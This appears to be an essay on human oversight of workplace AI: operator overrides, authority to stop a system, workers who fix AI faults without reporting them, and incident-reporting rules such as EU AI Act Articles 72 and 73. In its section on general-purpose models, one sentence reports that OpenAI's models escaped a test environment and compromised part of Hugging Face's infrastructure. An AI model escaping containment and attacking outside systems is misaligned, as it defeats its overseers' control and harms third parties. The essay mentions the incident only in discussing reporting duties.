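The operator in the second row is right in 60% of the overridden cases but still makes the results worse, because the AI would have done better in them. To judge an override policy, an employer has to compare both the operator's and the AI's answers with the outcome. Counting overrides or citing a few impressive rescues is not enough. Sometimes, as with bail, the employer can observe the result of only one answer.

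Judges may also care about things other than accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined the use of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. They found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who had a high risk of reoffending. Many judges think that young people are less to blame for their crimes, and the score did not measure blame. Some overrides that a researcher would count as errors by measuring only predictions are therefore disagreements about what the decision is for.

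### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules such as Article 14 can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the evidence suggests people cannot do what most of these policies expect. They often fail to notice errors, and their corrections can make decisions less accurate or less fair.

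His second objection is that oversight rules can lead to the use of flawed algorithms. If lawmakers believe that a human check makes a risky algorithm safe, they may allow a government agency to use one that they would otherwise have banned. The agency and the vendor can then blame the human whenever the algorithm does harm, so the rule also creates a moral crumple zone.

Green wants institutions to bear the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that tests support the form of oversight it proposes. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted the algorithm. Under such a rule, a hospital that relied on nurses to catch a sepsis model's mistakes would need evidence that its nurses do catch them at its planned staffing levels.

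That would be much better than a sentence in a manual, but operators would still need a right to override. Tests before deployment could not have covered a faulty update a year later, or a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses. Hart's ability to refuse was valuable because nobody had planned for that patient. Green's criticism applies most strongly to policies that treat the operator as the main safeguard, and much less to a right to override a system that has already passed serious tests.

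### Should operators stop freely and replace selectively?

The evidence on judges and the case for Hart's refusal point to a compromise. Operators could have wide freedom to stop an AI system, but should replace its output with their own answer only when they have relevant information that the system lacks. Stopping a system requires less knowledge than replacing its output. An engineer needs only a reasonable suspicion that something is wrong to stop an agent from deleting a database, whereas a caseworker who changes a risk score from 14 to 9 has to know that 9 is a better estimate.

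Wrongly pausing a system can also do less harm than wrongly replacing its output. Suppose that pausing a coding agent delays a team by one hour, while the mistake the engineer fears would take 50 hours to fix. A pause is worthwhile if the chance of that mistake is greater than one in 50. An engineer who pauses the agent ten times and is right once therefore saves the team 40 hours overall, whereas an operator who replaces ten outputs and is right once does a great deal of damage.

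Some dangerous industries already let workers stop a job without first having to know how to fix the problem or persuade a supervisor. US federal rules for offshore oil and gas operations require companies to give everyone on site the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone who receives the instruction must comply immediately, and a designated person then decides when it is safe to resume.

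Formal authority to stop work has also gone unused. In August 2012 workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leak in a pipe and tried to repair it with the unit running. Chevron's policy allowed any of them to stop the job. The US Chemical Safety Board later found that several people had felt uneasy and some had recommended shutting the unit down, but they left the decision to the managers present. The pipe ruptured, and a cloud of vapour surrounded 19 employees, who all escaped. After the fire that followed, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

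The workers at Richmond faced the same difficulty as a nurse who questions an alert. Shutting down a refinery unit is an expensive, visible step to prevent a disaster that might never happen. Employers who want workers to use their authority to stop work have to accept stops that turn out to be unnecessary. If managers question every such stop, workers will learn to wait until they are certain, when the pipe may already have burst.

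The compromise has limits in AI deployments. A judge can't pause neutrally, because keeping a defendant in jail while thinking it over is already a decision. A remote assistant may block a street by halting one robotaxi, or a city by halting the whole fleet. It makes sense to let any assistant stop a single car, but to leave stopping the fleet to a duty manager who can be reached within a minute or so. Being free to stop the system also doesn't help much if the operator isn't watching, as in Tempe.

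With Timpani, a stop could mean that a local nursing leader freezes next week's schedule, so that no one loses a shift until a person has looked into the complaint. Replacing the schedule would take more care, since giving one nurse the night off may leave a ward short. At the bedside, refusing an order leaves a sick patient without treatment, so nurses need a fast way to reach someone who can order an alternative. Hart's patient, for example, needed her blood pressure raised within minutes. A hospital that wants its nurses to refuse dangerous orders should name the doctor they can call and make sure that doctor has time to answer.

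## Do workers' repairs hide faults from those who could fix them?

When a worker refuses a dangerous order or corrects a wrong draft, they prevent the harm, but often nobody else learns that the AI made a mistake. Suppose software drafts 1,000 letters a week for a benefits office, and 50 of them contain an error. Caseworkers correct 45, and claimants complain about the other five. A manager who counts complaints sees a success rate of 99.5%, and the supplier hears about five faults at most. The manager decides that the letters need less checking and halves the time caseworkers have for it. If they then catch only 25 errors, 25 faulty letters go out each week instead of five, even though the software has not changed.

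Some failures leave even less trace. Wells and Park describe a ward where an "AI nurse" on a screen is supposed to make discharging patients easier. The system can't parse an older man's accent, and he throws a shoe at it because he doesn't understand how to follow up with his specialists. If Susan, the composite nurse in their account, then explains the appointments herself, the hospital will probably record an ordinary discharge. Outsiders know still less when a company keeps its count of human interventions private, as seven robotaxi developers did when a senator asked for it.

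There is good evidence that workers fix problems without telling anyone, and some evidence that managers wrongly take the lack of reports as a sign that the system is reliable. Evidence that managers cut staff for that reason is much harder to find.

### Nurses who fixed problems and moved on

The classic study, Tucker and Edmondson's *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), predates today's hospital AI. It draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. Tucker and Edmondson chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing.

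They saw 194 failures. Of these, 166 were "problems", meaning that something a nurse needed was missing, broken or late, or something got in the way. The other 28 were "errors", tasks that someone did wrongly or unnecessarily, such as preparing a patient for a colonoscopy that a specialist then cancelled.

In 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to continue the patient's care, without telling anyone or looking for the cause. Tucker and Edmondson generously counted any attempt to draw attention to a problem as a step towards a lasting solution, but only 7% of responses, about a dozen, qualified.

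A night nurse ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit, including some for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds within minutes, but whoever was responsible for the supply did not learn of the shortage, and the other unit now had less. By contrast, when an inexperienced intensive care nurse left a specialised bed on a cancer ward, a nurse there rang the intensive care manager so that it would not happen again. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

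The nurses worked hard. Nine of the ten whom the researchers watched for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes. Tucker and Edmondson blame three practices that hospitals usually regard as strengths: prizing nurses who take personal responsibility for solving problems, running wards so efficiently that nurses have no spare time, and "empowering" staff by withdrawing managers from daily work. In interviews, 70% of the nurses said they believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions alone.

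Fixing a problem is also satisfying, and it takes time the nurse could have spent reporting it. The problem then returns and the nurse fixes it again. This cycle can look stable for a long time, but the repeated effort gradually wears people out and makes them less willing to pursue causes. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures the hospital could have prevented, which would add up to 55 hours a day in a hospital with 100 such shifts.

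The 93% figure may not apply to AI errors. About a third of the observation took place at one small hospital, and the figure covers problems that interrupted the nurses' work, which they were almost certain to notice. Nurses may overlook an AI error, and then they can't report it. But correcting a wrong word in a draft takes seconds, so it may seem even less worth mentioning than a missing sheet.

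Workers are sometimes right to fix a problem without reporting it, since reporting every typing mistake would waste time. But a linen shortage affects one hospital, whereas hundreds of hospitals may use the same AI model. If a nurse at each one corrects the same fault without reporting it, the supplier may never learn of a fault it could fix for all of them at once.

### Pilots with private rulebooks

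Fear of punishment gives pilots another reason to keep quiet. Steen, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Dark knights*, studied a European airline that leases out aircraft with their crews, so its pilots often have to work with unfamiliar airports and other airlines' procedures. The evidence comes only from focus groups, although the subtitle includes the phrase "mixed methods". The three groups consisted of nine pilots, three people from the airline's safety department, and six inspectors from the national aviation authority. Each group met for about two hours, and the researchers sorted the comments into 44 codes and then eight themes.

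The pilots described doing a lot of work that wasn't in any manual. They kept private notebooks on how to handle different operations, and one called his a homemade standard operating procedure. Last-minute changes forced them to recalculate the aircraft's load under time pressure. One pilot said procedures may not get updated because those responsible "remain unaware, because we have already resolved the problem".

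Inspections did not necessarily reveal when pilots adapted procedures. In a discussion of minimum fuel rules, pilots said they often departed from the procedure when nobody was checking. One said he complied during a check and adapted again afterwards, so the inspector would have mistaken his compliance for his normal practice.

The safety department knew that some pilots had their own procedures, but saw this mainly as a lack of discipline. One member warned that 50 captains with 50 private rulebooks would confuse their first officers. This concern is fair because a private fix can create a new hazard for a colleague who doesn't know about it. But banning the notebooks would not remove the problems they were meant to solve.

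Steen and colleagues conclude that these adaptations can give managers a false impression of how well the system performs, and that relying on them makes the wider system brittle. The airline depends on its pilots' spare capacity but can't see how much is left. Pilots said exhaustion was common, and one inspector described how fatigue gradually comes to feel normal. A crew can therefore approach the limit of what it can handle while its flights still arrive on time.

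The study shows how a reserve can shrink unnoticed, but not how often this happens or whether it leads to accidents. Its 18 participants came from one airline and one regulator, and leased crews probably have to improvise more than crews who fly the same routes every week. Steen, Tucker and their colleagues also did not observe any manager deciding to cut jobs because of a clean record. Such decisions are plausible, especially where managers already want to save money, but these studies do not establish that they happen.

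### Where reports of AI faults go

Workers' reports achieve little if the people who receive them refuse to believe that the system could be wrong. In 1999 the UK Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system that sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Horizon was not AI, but the people who ran Post Office branches faced this problem. Many of them reported the shortfalls to a helpline, and some were told that nobody else was having such trouble. The Post Office demanded the money from them and prosecuted hundreds. In July 2025 the public inquiry found that the Post Office had maintained the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate, although some employees knew, or should have known, that it could be wrong. Someone with no stake in defending the software should therefore compare reports from different sites.

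Article 73 of the EU AI Act will give public authorities part of this job. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers must tell the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

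The European Commission says the reporting duty is meant to detect risks early. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a caseworker corrects a wrong benefit decision before it takes effect, there is normally nothing to report, even if the same fault has occurred 100 times before. Harm from AI in medical devices also falls outside Article 73 unless it involves a breach of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules.

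The duty does not yet apply in practice. The amended Act (marked-up version published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026) does not mention Article 73 by name, but it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and no system triggers the duty without that classification. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), gives the duty the same starting dates as the oversight rules in Articles 14 and 26, which are December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

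A separate reporting duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A developer's reports on its own tests also don't give nurses or caseworkers a place to send theirs.

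Article 72 may be more useful for revealing errors that workers have corrected. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for providers' monitoring plans. If the template covered how often users correct each system's output, providers would learn about many faults before anyone suffered serious harm.

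### How few AI problems reach the record

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices in a public database. These include devices that use AI, of which the agency had authorised 950 by August 2024. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well the database captures problems particular to AI devices.

Manufacturers must report faults, but reporting is voluntary for doctors, nurses and patients, the people most likely to notice a fault early. The reports that do arrive are hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the naming system for devices has no codes for AI, so researchers had to screen many reports by hand. Another team, in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched by manufacturer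 and product name. The reports' problem codes were little help, because one category covers both ordinary software and AI.

*From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Yet *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* explains that incident reporting assumes many near misses precede each serious accident. If that is true of AI, these reports include only a tiny share of the failures that somebody caught in time. The imbalance may be less extreme than it looks, because some of the other reports may describe faults that could have caused harm without calling them near misses.

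The review also cites a study in which 43 of 903 authorised AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled. A low recall rate could mean that the devices work well or that few people report their faults, and the number of recalls alone is not enough to tell which. The review warns that such reports do not provide reliable estimates of how often AI causes harm.

Hospitals were under-reporting adverse events long before they used AI. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that official records leave out more than 95% of the adverse events documented in patients' notes. That estimate covers only events that someone wrote down, and a nurse who corrects an AI summary before anyone uses it may leave no record of the error in the notes.

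Doctors using an AI scribe in a study by Dai and colleagues commented on just under 1% of its drafts. At the University of California, Davis, doctors who were checking AI scribe drafts for errors found a potentially serious one in 5.3%. If both systems made such errors equally often, the doctors in the first study reported fewer than one in five of them, even if every comment concerned a different error. The two systems may have differed in accuracy, so this only indicates how large the gap between errors and reports could be.

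### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has a channel designed for people who are afraid to report. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report an incident, even if nobody was harmed. NASA's staff may call them for details before removing their names from the report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

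A similar body for AI could take reports directly from nurses, caseworkers and remote assistants. It would have no product to sell and no power to fire them, and it could notice when workers at several organisations described the same fault. It should keep reporters' names until after the follow-up call, because a completely anonymous note about a strange alert may be impossible to investigate.

Voluntary reports would not show how common a fault was, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent. The channel might also attract fewer reports than it does in aviation, where pilots who have broken a rule gain protection by reporting. A nurse who corrects a draft has usually done nothing wrong, so she doesn't need that protection, and reporting would add to her paperwork. Even when people do need protection, offering it does not always persuade them to report. The pilots in *Dark knights*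 hid their workarounds even though aviation has widely adopted the principle that staff should not suffer for honest mistakes.

### Recording corrections without watching workers

Logging every correction is the obvious remedy, but it could make workers' jobs worse. Brad Goettl discussed with Hagland the work that a new tool can add to a nurse's shift. If a nurse corrects AI output 20 times a shift and needs a minute to write up each correction, logging takes 20 minutes, probably taken from patients or breaks.

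The log could also become another surveillance tool, like those that Kaiser's advice-line nurses criticised to The Markup. Managers could judge nurses slow if they logged many corrections, or careless if they logged few. Nurses who expected this would correct errors without logging them, or log trivial changes to look diligent, and the data would be useless for judging the software. The risk is particularly high where managers already punish people for overriding a system.

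Sampling would reduce the work. Suppose each nurse logs corrections on only one randomly chosen shift in ten, which brings the average cost down to two minutes a shift. A department with 600 nursing shifts a month would get 60 logs. If the logs show an average of 20 corrections with a standard deviation of 10, the margin of error is:

1.96 × 10 / √60 ≈ 2.5 corrections per shift

The department could easily see a jump from 20 corrections to 30 after a software update, but not a rise from 20 to 21. Sampling is a poor way to find rare faults, because a fault that occurs once a month has a nine in ten chance of falling on a shift that nobody logs. Staff should therefore report any error that could have caused serious harm, on any shift.

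A one-click flag suits faults that are easy to notice but tedious to describe. The nurse presses a button next to the wrong output, and the software saves the output, the time and its own version number. At two seconds each, 20 flags take 40 seconds, and someone can later ask the nurse about a few of them in detail. Nurses also need a way to flag a missed problem from the patient's record, because when the software fails to raise an alert, there is no output to flag.

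Software can also compare each AI draft with the final version, which takes none of the workers' time. However, the comparison doesn't separate stylistic changes from corrections of dangerous mistakes, and it records every change a worker makes. An employer can limit the intrusion by giving managers only totals for each department and software version, without names. These totals are enough to detect a bad update, although for a team of three they would hardly be anonymous.

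Reporting faults could be worth the effort even if the gain were small. If reporting took two minutes a shift and led to repairs that removed a tenth of the 33 minutes lost by the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study, each nurse would save more than a minute overall. That saving depends on someone making the repairs.

### Who acts on what workers report

Workers stop reporting problems when nothing changes. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues used to suggest improvements, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying". The researchers recommend that managers spend part of every shift on the ward, admit their own mistakes and follow up on suggestions. They argue that a hospital learns most from a "noisy complainer", an employee who solves the immediate problem and tells the manager and the department responsible.

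*The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) reports that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic now help to shape AI investments and the design of tools. Involving staff this early could prevent faults that a bedside nurse would foresee, such as a discharge screen that can't recognize the speech of patients with an accent.

But nurses at Kaiser and HCA, among other employers, have complained publicly about monitoring and AI-made schedules. A few nurses on a design committee can't anticipate every fault, and consulting nurses about a tool doesn't give them the power to get it repaired later. To show that staff have a real say, a hospital could publish how many AI faults staff reported, how many it or the supplier fixed, and how long the repairs took. It could also let staff suspend a tool if a serious fault isn't fixed by an agreed deadline.
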